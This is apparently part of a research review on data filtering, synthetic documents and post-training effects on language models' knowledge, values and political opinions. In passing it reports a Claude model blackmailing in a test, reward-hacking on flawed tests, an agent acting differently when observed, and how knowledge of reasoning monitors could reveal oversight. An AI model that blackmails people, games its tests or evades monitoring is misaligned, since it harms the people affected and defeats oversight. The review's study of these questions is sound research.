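The Next Web (2026) reported that Anthropic blamed Claude's blackmail on internet text that portrays AI as evil. Kutasov and colleagues' evidence for this is indirect. A Claude model misbehaved more in a test scenario when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that the model was falling back on what it had read about AI in general. Adding stories about AI behaving well to its training improved its behaviour, but such stories might help whatever the cause of the misbehaviour. Removing the stories about evil AI would be a more direct test. Tice and colleagues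 have come closest to this by training a model on filtered data, but their filter also removed much other text.

There is also reason to doubt that stories are the root of the problem. An AI system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. A capable enough system could work this out without reading any science fiction. Filtering might then make weaker models look safer but have little effect on stronger ones.

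Removing the text could also do harm. A model that knows nothing about AI risk would be less useful to safety researchers and to officials who want advice on the subject. It might also learn the wrong lessons from its own training. Suppose a badly designed programming test rewards cheating. A model that has never read about this problem may be less likely to try cheating, but if it does cheat and gets rewarded, it has less information for working out that the test was flawed and that its developers didn't want it to cheat.

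Nobody has tested this last worry properly. The filtered model scored 48% on general ability tests and the unfiltered one 49%, but none of those tests covers AI safety. Before post-training, the filtered model's answers to a personality questionnaire were closer to random, and Tice and colleagues think it may not have learned well how an AI system should behave.

Tice and colleagues don't recommend removing all this text. Once they had included good examples, filtering added little, and they judge it not worth the effort and the lost data. They see a case for removing some material, such as detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model infer when someone is watching. That would take a far more precise classifier than their blocklist.

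### Using the method to instil other values

The method works whether or not the chosen values are good. Baines and colleagues' documents taught models to seek profit about as well as they taught them to follow fair rules. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) used the method to teach compassion for animals. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 synthetic documents, and it then scored 77% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare. A model trained on questions and answers with similar content scored 40%, though it was trained on far fewer tokens about the subject.

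The documents described respected institutions that got better results by taking animal welfare into account, without ever instructing the model to care about animals. References to trusted authorities worked especially well. A company could commission similar documents about its products, or a government about its policies, and no single document would need to look like propaganda.

Tice and colleagues recognise that someone could use their method to make a model less aligned, but they say the effect is modest and there are easier ways to do it. The effect was modest when they added bad examples throughout training, but adding them at the end raised the misalignment rate from 45% to 74% before post-training. After post-training, the rate was 43%, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. This would also be cheap, since Tice and colleagues paid about $500 to generate a billion tokens of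 synthetic text and the late additions used half as many. Their claim that there are easier ways is stronger, since Baines and colleagues changed a model's choices with just 164 examples.

A developer could also adapt the blocklist. Its second rule removes documents that contain a term such as "robot" alongside negative words such as "kills". If the developer replaced "robot" with the name of a ruling party and "kills" with words such as "corrupt", the rule would remove much of the criticism of the party and keep much of the praise. Tice and colleagues' results show that removing text about a subject can change a model's choices on that subject, but they don't show how far this rule would change a model's opinion of the party.

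Asking the model about its values might not reveal the change. After the 164 conflicting examples, Baines and colleagues' charter model mostly chose profit, but in conversation it still endorsed the charter about as often as before. Later training can also unintentionally undo a planted value. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that the advantage of their documents disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated examples. This gives some protection to a company building on someone else's model, but further training could just as easily erase a value that the original developer added for safety.

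## Dangerous subjects removed from training data

Values that a developer adds with synthetic documents can fade after a little further training, but facts kept out of the data seem harder to put back. The best evidence comes from attempts to stop models learning science that could help someone build a weapon. These results serve as a benchmark for work on values, because researchers can test what a model knows more easily than they can test its attitudes.

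Most of this work concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Users can fine-tune such a model until it stops refusing dangerous requests, but that helps them less if the model never learned the answers.

### The Deep Ignorance filter

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining text. They tried to remove what they call biothreat proxy knowledge, meaning virology and laboratory techniques related to bioweapons but fairly harmless in themselves. WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test, measures this knowledge.

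Their filter has two stages. For the first, a large language model listed technical terms from each of 15,231 papers on the target subjects. The team dropped terms that were too common in ordinary biology papers, which left a blocklist of 6,178 terms. A document with at least two of these terms goes on to the second stage, a small language model fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents. This model scores long documents in pieces, and the filter deletes the whole document if any piece scores above 0.0105, a low threshold that strongly favours recall. Building and running both stages took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

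The team compared two versions of the filter. The strong filter skipped the second stage and deleted everything the blocklist flagged, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the midtraining documents. The weak filter did the same in pretraining but used both stages in midtraining, where it deleted 4.96% of the documents. All the models trained on the same total amount of text.

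Most of the deleted pages probably didn't contain the targeted knowledge. A language model labelled a sample of about 75,000 web pages that the blocklist had flagged, and put only about 8,500 of them, or 11%, in the target category. The blocklist includes terms as ordinary as "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine". On a labelled test set, it had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%, but the web sample is a better guide because more than a third of the test set consisted of target documents, which are much rarer on the web.

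A model can score 46% on WMDP-Bio by always picking the longest answer, whereas guessing would score 25%. To reduce the effect of such shortcuts, O'Brien and colleagues dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. They also used a second format, in which the software never shows the model the options together and checks which one the model gives the highest probability. Guessing would score 25% in this format too.

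| Training data | Biothreat, multiple choice | Biothreat, options not shown | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

In the harder format, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. General ability hardly changed, even though most of the deleted pages were harmless. But the general tests cover knowledge and common sense, not opinions, so they wouldn't show, for example, whether removing so many pages about vaccines changed how a model talks about vaccination.

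The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of biothreat text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best post-training defences. One of those defences, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal activity on a dangerous subject. It quickly stopped working even when the team fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia articles unrelated to bioweapons, whereas the filtered models gained no knowledge of bioweapons.

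Filtering the training data gave no protection when the prompt contained the answer. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking helped in these cases, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with text supplied in the prompt.

The team also tried to plant false beliefs by adding papers that a language model had rewritten with wrong facts. This worked no better than filtering alone, and on some tests it raised the biothreat score. The team suspects that the rewritten papers were too inconsistent to teach the model a coherent set of false beliefs.

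### Anthropic's comparison of classifiers

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) described a similar experiment at Anthropic in the same month, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The experiment compared six classification methods. The method that used the least compute counted the names of dangerous things in a document. Another flagged text that a model specialised in weapons material predicted much better than an ordinary model did. The method that used the most compute gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large Anthropic model, a written description of harmful content and asked it to judge each document.

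Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents to test the classifiers on, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some by answering either weapons-related questions or ordinary science questions. The classifier that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on these, with an F1 of 0.96. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, came second with 0.94. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on a whole pretraining corpus, so they used the small model, either alone or followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a two-step filter.

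Researchers had to train new models to find out which filter worked. The small classifier alone reduced weapons knowledge, while the two-step filter slightly increased it, even though it included the large model, which had the best test score. Chen and colleagues think that real web pages differed too much from the synthetic test documents and that a short written description may not capture what counts as harmful. The large model had also written the test documents, which may have inflated its score.

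With the chosen filter and threshold, accuracy on a test of weapons knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues call this a 33% reduction because they count only the part of the score above the 25% that guessing would give:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%.

So the filter removed a third of what was already a small amount of knowledge. By the same formula, O'Brien and colleagues' filters removed 42% to 50% of the knowledge measured by multiple-choice questions and nearly all of it in the harder format, though the two teams used different questions and models. Chen and colleagues found no significant loss in prose, code, general knowledge or harmless chemistry and biology. They didn't test whether fine-tuning could restore what the model had lost.

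### Filtering single tokens

Rathi and Radford wanted to filter single tokens instead of whole documents, so they first needed a label for every token. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject.

The labels came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. Claude models described each feature and picked out the medical ones, about 600. A token counts as medical if it strongly activates at least two of these. The label then spreads to neighbouring tokens that activate at least one, so it covers all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".

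Labelling a whole corpus this way would be too slow, so Rathi and Radford used the labels to train a faster classifier. It combines two small language models, one that processes text forwards and one that processes it backwards, because a word's meaning can depend on the words on either side of it. For example, the surrounding words show whether "virus" means a disease or a computer program. The classifier's F1 score was 0.89.

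They measured the effect as a compute slowdown. Suppose that training on filtered data with computing power C gives a certain loss on medical text, and that an unfiltered model reaches the same loss with only C′. Then

slowdown = C / C′.

For models with 1.8 billion parameters, filtering documents caused a slowdown of about 30-fold. Replacing medical tokens with a blank marker caused one of over 7,000-fold, meaning that the model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computing power. That model also scored about the same as guessing on two medical exams. The slowdown grew with model size. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports a similar trend in protein sequence models, where removing viral proteins hurt performance on viruses more in larger models.

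Fine-tuning a finished model takes much less compute than training a new one, so a 7,000-fold slowdown doesn't make an attacker's work 7,000 times as hard. Rathi and Radford compared their models with one treated by RMU, a common method for making a finished model unlearn a subject. To match the unfiltered model on medical text, the token-filtered model needed 13 times as much fine-tuning as the RMU model, and the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as much.

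*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) found a smaller advantage for token filtering. In its models with a billion parameters, undoing token filtering took about twice as much fine-tuning as undoing document filtering. The paper's own method filters documents and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, adds one step that makes the model worse at predicting some of the deleted documents. This method did little damage to general ability, and undoing it took 20 times as much fine-tuning as undoing document filtering alone.

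Twenty times as much was still only 2.1 million tokens of further training, compared with 0.1 million for document filtering alone. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models had withstood 305 million. But the two studies used very different tests. Glarou and Jaggi counted how many tokens a model needed to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one, whereas O'Brien and colleagues asked questions about specific facts. A model may pick up the style and vocabulary of medical papers long before it learns the facts in them, so claims about how long filtering lasts mean little unless the reader knows which test was used.

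Token filtering is sensitive to wrong labels. Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens. They randomly flipped some of the classifier's labels and trained new models on the data filtered with them. Flipping 5% of the labels, for instance, would raise the error rate to about 15%. Small increases like this made the filter much less effective, and each further increase mattered less.

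Imprecise labels harmed filtering less than wrong ones did. When Rathi and Radford gave every token the label of its whole document, the resulting classifier filtered only slightly worse. A strong token classifier trained on a weak one's labels also outperformed the weak one, which wasn't true of document classifiers. These results may not hold for every subject, because real errors aren't random. A classifier that consistently misses one branch of medicine leaves that branch in the data, even if its overall error rate is low.

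### Routing instead of deleting

When a filter misses a dangerous text, the model learns from it as from any other. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to limit this damage. In ordinary training, each text can change any of the model's weights. With gradient routing, flagged text can change only a small part of the network, which the developer deletes after training.

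When training confines what a model learns from flagged text to a removable part of the model, what it learns from unflagged text on the same subject tends to end up there too. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. Training on the flagged text first builds useful features in the removable part. Those features then help the model predict unflagged text on the same subject, so training puts less pressure on the rest of the model to learn the subject. In one experiment, they routed only the word "California" to a single position in the model's internal activity, and words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" became associated with the same position.

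In another experiment, they routed just 20 virology-related words, such as "virus" and "vaccine", in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They deleted the removable part, repaired the general damage with brief training on ordinary text, and retrained the model on two virology documents. Its loss on virology text was still 0.182 higher than before the deletion, but its loss on ordinary text was only 0.032 higher. The gap was almost as large when they excluded the 20 words from the calculation, so the deletion had affected more than those words.

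Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) improved the technique in *Beyond Data Filtering* and called their version selective gradient masking. Training on text that clearly belongs to the target subject changes only the removable part of the network. The model trains on some clearly harmless text with that part switched off, so that it can work after the part is removed. All other text trains the whole network.

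They tested how much the model still learned from unflagged text by trying to remove Spanish from a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They defined

leakage = (tokens from which an ordinary model would learn as much) / (target tokens that the classifier missed).

In one run, the classifier missed 144 million Spanish tokens, but the final model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens. That is a leakage of about 0.7%, whereas leakage with deletion is always 100%. In the largest model tested this way, with 64 million parameters, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% even when the classifier missed up to 40% of the Spanish text.

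Routing reduces the effect of dangerous documents that the classifier misses. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 dangerous documents and the classifier misses 100. If the developer simply deletes the flagged documents, the model learns from all 100 that were missed. With routing and a leakage of 2%, it learns about as much as it would from two. Harmless text flagged by mistake is still mostly lost, because what the model learns from it goes into the part of the model that the developer deletes. But since missed documents matter less, the developer can raise the classifier's threshold and flag less harmless text.

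An experiment with biology articles from Wikipedia shows the benefit on a more realistic subject. Shilov and colleagues compared their method with two filters, using a model with 254 million parameters. The table shows the percentage of training compute that was in effect wasted for each subject. A value of 95% means that an unfiltered model would do as well with 5% of the compute.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | Other subjects |
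|---|---|---|---|
| Delete biology articles | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Delete related articles too | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

Masking removed the most biology knowledge and damaged knowledge of related subjects less than the stricter filter did. Performance on other subjects was slightly worse with masking than without any filtering. Both filters improved that performance, because more text on those subjects replaced the text they removed. Fine-tuning restored the biology knowledge about as slowly after masking as after strict filtering.

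The models in these tests are tiny, and Spanish is unusually easy to separate from English. Leakage fell as the models grew, but Shilov and colleagues measured it only up to 64 million parameters. If the method works at scale, it will also make censorship easier, since a censor would need to find only some of the unwanted text.

### Why knowledge may differ from disposition

Filtering toxic text has been less successful. The model Longpre and colleagues trained with their strictest filter was still fairly toxic, and a model Maini and colleagues trained only on the safest pages complied with more harmful requests than their model trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues tested several versions of Maini and colleagues' models and found that filtering didn't consistently make them more resistant to fine-tuning.

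O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on what the filter is meant to remove. A precise scientific fact appears in few documents, and a model that hasn't read them can't easily work it out. Being rude or going along with a bad request takes no special knowledge, so a model can learn either behavior from almost any text about people. Li and colleagues' argument that a model benefits from seeing bad examples would then apply to dispositions but not to facts.

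Tice and colleagues' experiment fits this explanation, since post-training more than halved the benefit of removing writing about AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

Even so, O'Brien and colleagues offer the idea as speculation, and nobody has tested it directly by filtering a fact and a disposition out of the same model. The existing studies differ in model size, filters, post-training and how they measure success. A knowledge test checks whether the answer is right, while a compliance test usually checks whether the model tries to help. A model with no knowledge of virology might agree to help with a bioweapon and get everything wrong, in which case the filtering would have succeeded by the knowledge test and failed by the compliance test.

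Rathi and Radford have a different explanation, based on an experiment in which they trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions but answer others. The model trained without medical tokens refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more of the other questions. Knowing less about medicine had made the model easier to control, which seems to contradict the idea that a model must know about something harmful to respond to it well.

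They suggest that the model was separating familiar words from unfamiliar ones. In support of this, the filtered models could tell medical text from other text almost as well as the unfiltered model could, but they struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. Separating words by familiarity works for medicine, which has its own vocabulary, but not for toxicity, because most toxic remarks use words that also appear in harmless text. The model trained on filtered documents learned the refusals poorly and turned down many ordinary questions too, possibly because document filtering leaves scattered medical words in the data, so they aren't wholly unfamiliar.

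Both explanations could be right, since one is about what a model can learn from the remaining text and the other is about how easily later training can target a subject. Researchers could test them separately by filtering out knowledge that people express in everyday words, such as how to win a victim's trust in a scam. The model should stay ignorant of the methods if O'Brien and colleagues are right, and it should still be hard to train it to refuse only requests about scams if Rathi and Radford are right.

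One small experiment suggests that dispositions may be separable too. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent to move around a grid that contained a diamond and a ghost. The trainers wanted it to go to the diamond, but they could only sometimes see which one it had reached, and the agent could tell when. Ordinary training taught it to avoid the ghost when observed and to go to a nearby ghost when not. With routing, the two behaviours developed in separate parts of the network, and the trainers could use only the part that sought the diamond. Routing with 5% of outcomes observable worked about as well as the other methods with 30%. However, a language model's values are far less clearly divided than the two behaviours in this experiment.

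Chen and colleagues propose filtering out material related to misalignment as well as weapons. They would remove research papers that describe how an AI system could deceive its developers, along with documents that encourage such deception. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, this filter could keep a model from learning specific techniques but would do less to change its willingness to deceive.

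The same reasoning applies to political censorship. A massacre or corruption scandal has its own names, dates and places, so a filter could probably keep a model from learning about it. Support for the government responsible is much harder to instill or remove by filtering. But a model that knows nothing about the massacre can't take it into account when someone asks whether to trust that government, unless the user supplies an article about it or the model can search for one.

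## Political opinions in post-training data

Filtering web text may do little to change whether a model supports a government, but post-training can teach such opinions directly by showing the model which answers to give. Post-training also uses much less data. The Olmo 3 recipe that Tice and colleagues followed has only 150,000 pairs of answers for DPO. Many of the SFT and DPO examples deal with coding, reasoning or software tools, so political examples are a small share, and a classifier that removes some of them can change the balance of opinion considerably.

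### Selecting the examples

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) documents the filters that Nvidia used for one of its open models, which trained on more than 18 million post-training examples. Other language models, called teachers, wrote many of the examples, including the reasoning that leads up to each answer. Nvidia first discarded malformed examples, such as ones that use a software tool without defining it, and then reasoning that keeps repeating the same phrases. It also removed every example that matched patterns such as "our nation", "our party" or "our values", because it had noticed that text from some teachers occasionally favored a political entity or promoted nationalistic narratives.

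That last filter is a blocklist, so it might flag a company's mission statement for containing "our values" and miss a teacher's defense of a government if the teacher never writes "our".

Developers also use classifiers to find political topics. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) starts from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues, which also covers religion, science and entertainment. A language model keeps only the topics that are politically or socially controversial and have a clear left and right side. For each topic, a language model writes four requests, which ask for the good or bad points of the left or right position, and a judge model scores how helpful the trained model's answers are. If the classifier misses a political dispute, the training leaves it out, and the model may keep treating its two sides differently. Some developers also select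 pretraining data by topic. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) does this to keep Russian state propaganda out of its Russian-language text.

### A filter that decides which opinions count

A stance classifier labels the position a text takes. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, used one to build training data for group alignment, which trains a model to answer as a particular group would. They wanted to know whether group alignment also changes a model's sycophancy, its tendency to agree with or flatter users. They aligned four models with 13 American groups, including Democrats, Republicans and people with low incomes.

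Zhao and colleagues started from 1,506 survey questions. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, turned each question into a chat message and wrote replies that argued for each possible answer. The same model then labelled each reply as a stance, a refusal or a hedge, and the researchers kept only the stances. If an answer had no replies left, they dropped the question, which reduced the set to 1,330. In each group's training pairs, the preferred reply argues for the group's most common answer, and the rejected reply argues for a different one.

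The filter therefore determines which opinions the model can learn. If GPT-OSS-120B refuses to argue for an unpopular answer, the filter removes the whole question, including the arguments for every other answer. It also removes the view that a question has no simple answer, because it treats that view as a hedge. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the filter is part of what they are testing, but they did not measure how often it mislabels replies. They gave Democrats and Republicans the same questions and the same number of pairs, so a biased filter couldn't have given one side more examples, though it could have left one side with a narrower range of arguments.

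Filtering out hedges probably affected the results. After SFT, every model became more direct by more than a point on a five-point scale, whichever group it was aligned with. After DPO, the models were about as direct as they had been at the start. The filter would be expected to produce this difference, because in SFT the model imitates replies that never hedge. In DPO, both replies in each pair take a firm stance, so the model learns nothing about hedging from comparing them. Zhao and colleagues did not train a model on unfiltered replies, which would have tested this explanation.

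DPO improved the models' match with Democrats' most common answers by 6 percentage points more than their match with Republicans'. Zhao and colleagues suggest possible reasons, including that the models already leaned towards Democrats, but did not test them. The training also affected replies to Reddit posts that gave almost no hint of the author's politics. In these posts, users described personal conflicts in which other readers judged them to be in the wrong. Models aligned with Democrats gave these users more emotional validation than models aligned with Republicans did, by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale.

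### From a mix of opinions to a preference

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how the balance of opinions in post-training data affects a model. They used questions from OpinionQA, a collection of American opinion surveys, and compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people with at most a high school education, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. They kept only the questions on which the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale, which left 200 questions for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion.

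The researchers trained on half the questions, with 25 rewordings of each, and held out the other half. They varied the share of training examples that gave the first group's answer from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten percentage points. They used three base models, meaning models without any post-training: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B. They trained each model in five ways: SFT alone, SFT followed by DPO, SFT followed by GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order. They varied the mix of answers only in the last stage of training and used an even mix in any earlier stages.

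To measure the result, Liu and colleagues counted how many of the model's answers matched each group's most common answer. If n₁ answers match the first group and n₂ match the second, the agreement score is

Agr(p) = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂),

where p is the first group's share of the training examples. A score of 0.5 means that the model sides with both groups equally often. The amplification score measures how much further the model leans than its data:

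Amp(p) = Agr(p) − p when p is above 0.5, and p − Agr(p) when p is below 0.5.

For example, if 60% of the answers in a model's training data are Democratic and the model sides with Democrats 72% of the time, its amplification is 12 percentage points. A model can have a negative score and still clearly favour Democrats. If the data were 90% Democratic and the model sided with Democrats 75% of the time, its amplification would be −15 points.

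The table shows the amplification for each path in percentage points, averaged over the three models and three pairs of groups. "Covered" questions are those whose rewordings appeared in training. The highest possible average is 25 points.

| Training path | Covered questions | Uncovered questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | 16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 8.9 | −7.7 |
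| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | 4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | 12.9 | −8.8 |

On covered questions, the models amplified the imbalance in 44 of 45 combinations of model, path and pair of groups. On uncovered questions, the models still moved towards the majority in their data, but by less. Their agreement scores changed mostly as the mix went from 30% to 70%, and hardly at all beyond that. They also more often gave answers that matched neither group, on roughly 8% to 19% of the questions.

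The amplification persisted when Liu and colleagues added up to five general-knowledge questions for every opinion example, and when they started from models that had already gone through ordinary post-training. It largely disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, though the models still leaned towards the majority view in their data.

### Why the models went further than their data

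The way the score counts answers explains part of the amplification. Suppose 70% of the examples for a question give answer A. A model that learned this exactly would give A a probability of 70%, but the agreement score counts only the most probable answer, so the model would appear to choose A every time. When Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities instead, amplification fell on every path, most of all for SFT, but did not disappear. Counting only the most probable answer still matters in practice, because an assistant that usually gives that answer will rarely tell users the minority view.

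DPO amplifies an imbalance for a further reason. Its training objective implies that, for an ideal model trained to completion,

odds after = odds before × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β),

where "odds" means the probability of A divided by that of B, p is the share of pairs that prefer A, and β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. Liu and colleagues set β to 0.1, which is a common choice. With 60% of pairs preferring A, the odds grow by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so an ideal model that started out undecided would choose A 98% of the time. Real training stops well short of this. With 60% Democratic answers, the Llama model sided with Democrats on 75% of the covered questions.

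GRPO should in principle amplify even more. If the reward goes to A 60% of the time, a model that always answers A earns it 60% of the time, while a model that answers A 60% of the time earns it only 52% (0.6² + 0.4²). But if all eight answers GRPO samples for a question are the same, they earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from that question. DPO makes a model's answers more uniform, and Liu and colleagues suggest that this is why GRPO amplified least when it came after DPO. The low score for that path may therefore reflect weak training rather than fairness.

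A more serious problem is that the models partly learned option numbers instead of opinions. They answered by giving the number of an option, and the rewordings changed the questions but not the options. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the options, the effect of the training mix usually reversed too. A model that had learned the opinion itself would have chosen the same answer under its new number. Liu and colleagues point out that ordinary assistants are also sensitive to the order of options, but that doesn't make the numbers a better measure of values. Training with the options in random order would show how much of the effect remains.

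### Undoing a preference

If a model favours one side, its developer can try to correct the bias with more training. Liu and colleagues tested this with eleven versions of Llama, ranging from one that never sided with Democrats on the questions covered to one that almost always did.

A second round of SFT with a mix of between 40% and 60% Democratic answers made all eleven models side with both parties equally, whatever their starting point. SFT teaches a model to reproduce its current examples, so the model ends up roughly balanced when those examples are.

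DPO on balanced data barely changed the models' preferences. This matches the formula, because p / (1 − p) is 1 when p is 0.5, which leaves the odds unchanged. Correcting a strong preference took a clear majority of opposing answers. The model trained only on Republican answers became neutral after DPO with 70% Democratic answers, and favoured Democrats with 80%.

GRPO could not correct that model. Even when the reward always favoured the Democratic answer, the model still gave mostly Republican answers, presumably because it so rarely produced a Democratic answer for GRPO to reward. Paths that used both DPO and GRPO after SFT were generally the hardest to correct. When GRPO came last, no mix could restore balance for 4 of the 11 Llama versions, 5 of the Qwen versions and 8 of the OLMo versions.

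A corrected model can also be less stable than it looks. Liu and colleagues compared Llama models that favoured Democrats after two stages of training. Some had already favoured Democrats after the first stage, while others had favoured Republicans until the second. When the researchers halved the second stage's changes to the weights, 1% of the consistent models' Democratic answers flipped to the Republican answer, compared with 59% for the models that had switched. The researchers could not have detected this difference from the agreement score before the test.

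### Passing a preference to another model

Developers often train a smaller model, the student, on the answers of a larger one, the teacher. Liu and colleagues made pairs of Llama teachers with opposite preferences and had them answer 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary tests, covering sentence comprehension, general knowledge and school mathematics. They then trained three students on the answers and included no opinion questions in the training data.

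The students picked up a little of their teachers' preferences. The two teachers in a pair differed in agreement by an average of 62.8 percentage points on the covered questions. Students trained on their answers differed by only 1.5 to 5.6 points, depending on the student model. But the average difference was in the same direction as the teachers' for every training path, test, pair of groups and student model.

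The teachers' tendency to favor certain option numbers explains some of this. On the sentence test, which also uses numbered options, the two teachers in a pair differed by as much as 65 percentage points in how often they answered "1". But preferences also passed to students through the general-knowledge test, which uses letters, and the mathematics test, where the teacher writes out a solution. A stance filter would remove nothing from mathematics solutions. The effect is small, so a developer may reasonably worry more about opinions in the training data, but it is still a reason to test a student's opinions even when the data contain none.

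### From a filter's errors to a model's opinions

Liu and colleagues chose their mixes by hand, but a biased filter can produce the same imbalance. Suppose a set of opinion examples is split evenly between answers from college graduates and answers from people with at most a high school education. If a filter keeps 90% of the graduates' answers and 70% of the others', perhaps because it misclassifies plain language as low quality, graduates' answers make up 56% of what remains.

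Developers usually apply several filters. Three filters with the same keep rates and independent errors would leave 73% of the graduates' answers and 34% of the others', turning an even mix into one of about 68 to 32. To get from an even mix to 70 to 30 with a single filter, a developer would have to delete 57% of one side's answers and keep all of the other's. Someone comparing the data before and after would easily notice that, but each of the three smaller filters could pass for an ordinary, somewhat inaccurate one.

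The education results suggest how this might affect a model. After SFT and then DPO, the Llama model sided with graduates on 46% of the covered questions when the final mix was even, and on 97% when it was 70 to 30. Linear interpolation between those results gives about 62% for one filter and 92% for three.

| Filtering | Graduates' share of examples | Model sides with graduates (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
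| None | 50% | 46% |
| One filter | 56% | about 62% |
| Three filters | 68% | about 92% |

The last two figures are only an illustration, since Liu and colleagues trained no model on those exact mixes and the true curve may not be straight. The effect would be smaller on questions that the training data didn't cover, or if the model reasoned before answering. Real filters also tend to make some of the same mistakes. If the second filter would reject the same texts as the first, most of those texts are already gone, so it adds little to the imbalance. But someone who wanted to slant a model, such as a government that decides what training data may contain, could choose filters whose errors add up.

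### The political balance of real training data

Real training data do not start with an even mix of political opinions. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled text from the training data of three open model families for *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, which they have since revised with newer classifiers. Two language models classified each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Nearly all of the text was neutral, a category that includes everything without a clear political side.

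| Training data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Olmo 3, midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| Olmo 3, SFT | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| Olmo 3, DPO | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |
| Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |

Post-training data contain less political text than pretraining data, but their political text leans much further left. This skew may have come from other language models rather than from a filter that removed right-leaning answers. Language models write many post-training examples, and earlier studies have found that large commercial models tend to lean left.

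On a test set of American news articles, the classifier found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, which suggests that the real skew could be larger than the table shows. But political text is very rare in these datasets, so even a low error rate on neutral text could distort the ratios. If the classifier mislabelled just 1% of the neutral SFT documents as political, those would make up more than a third of all the documents it labelled as political. For three of the pretraining and midtraining datasets, Ceron and colleagues also counted articles by the known leaning of the outlets that published them. This method, which needs no text classifier, showed a skew in the same direction.

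They then compared the data with the models' own opinions on eight policy issues, including welfare, migration and the environment. For the models, they used 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries. They reworded each statement and varied the instructions, which gave 72 versions, and sampled 30 answers to each. For the data, another classifier decided whether each document supported or opposed a policy, and the score was

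(supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents).

Across the eight issues, the average correlation between a model's opinions and those in its training data was 0.88. The correlations ranged from 0.66 (not statistically significant) for Pythia to 0.96 for Olmo 3 after SFT. Olmo 3's base model leaned in the same direction as the later versions on every issue, though less strongly.

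### What the correlation leaves open

Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation doesn't prove that the data caused the opinions. Proving this would require changing the data and retraining the model, as Liu and colleagues did on a much smaller scale.

Another difficulty is that the datasets resemble each other. The pretraining datasets come from developers with different filters, but their average correlation across the eight issues was 0.96. A model's opinions would therefore correlate strongly with almost any of these datasets, including ones it never trained on. Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, encountered this problem when they studied 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion and voting rights. Two versions of OLMo had correlations of 0.57 and 0.63 with Dolma, the dataset they were trained on, and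 no significant correlation with the views of surveyed Americans. But GPT-4o, whose training data are secret, also correlated significantly with Dolma.

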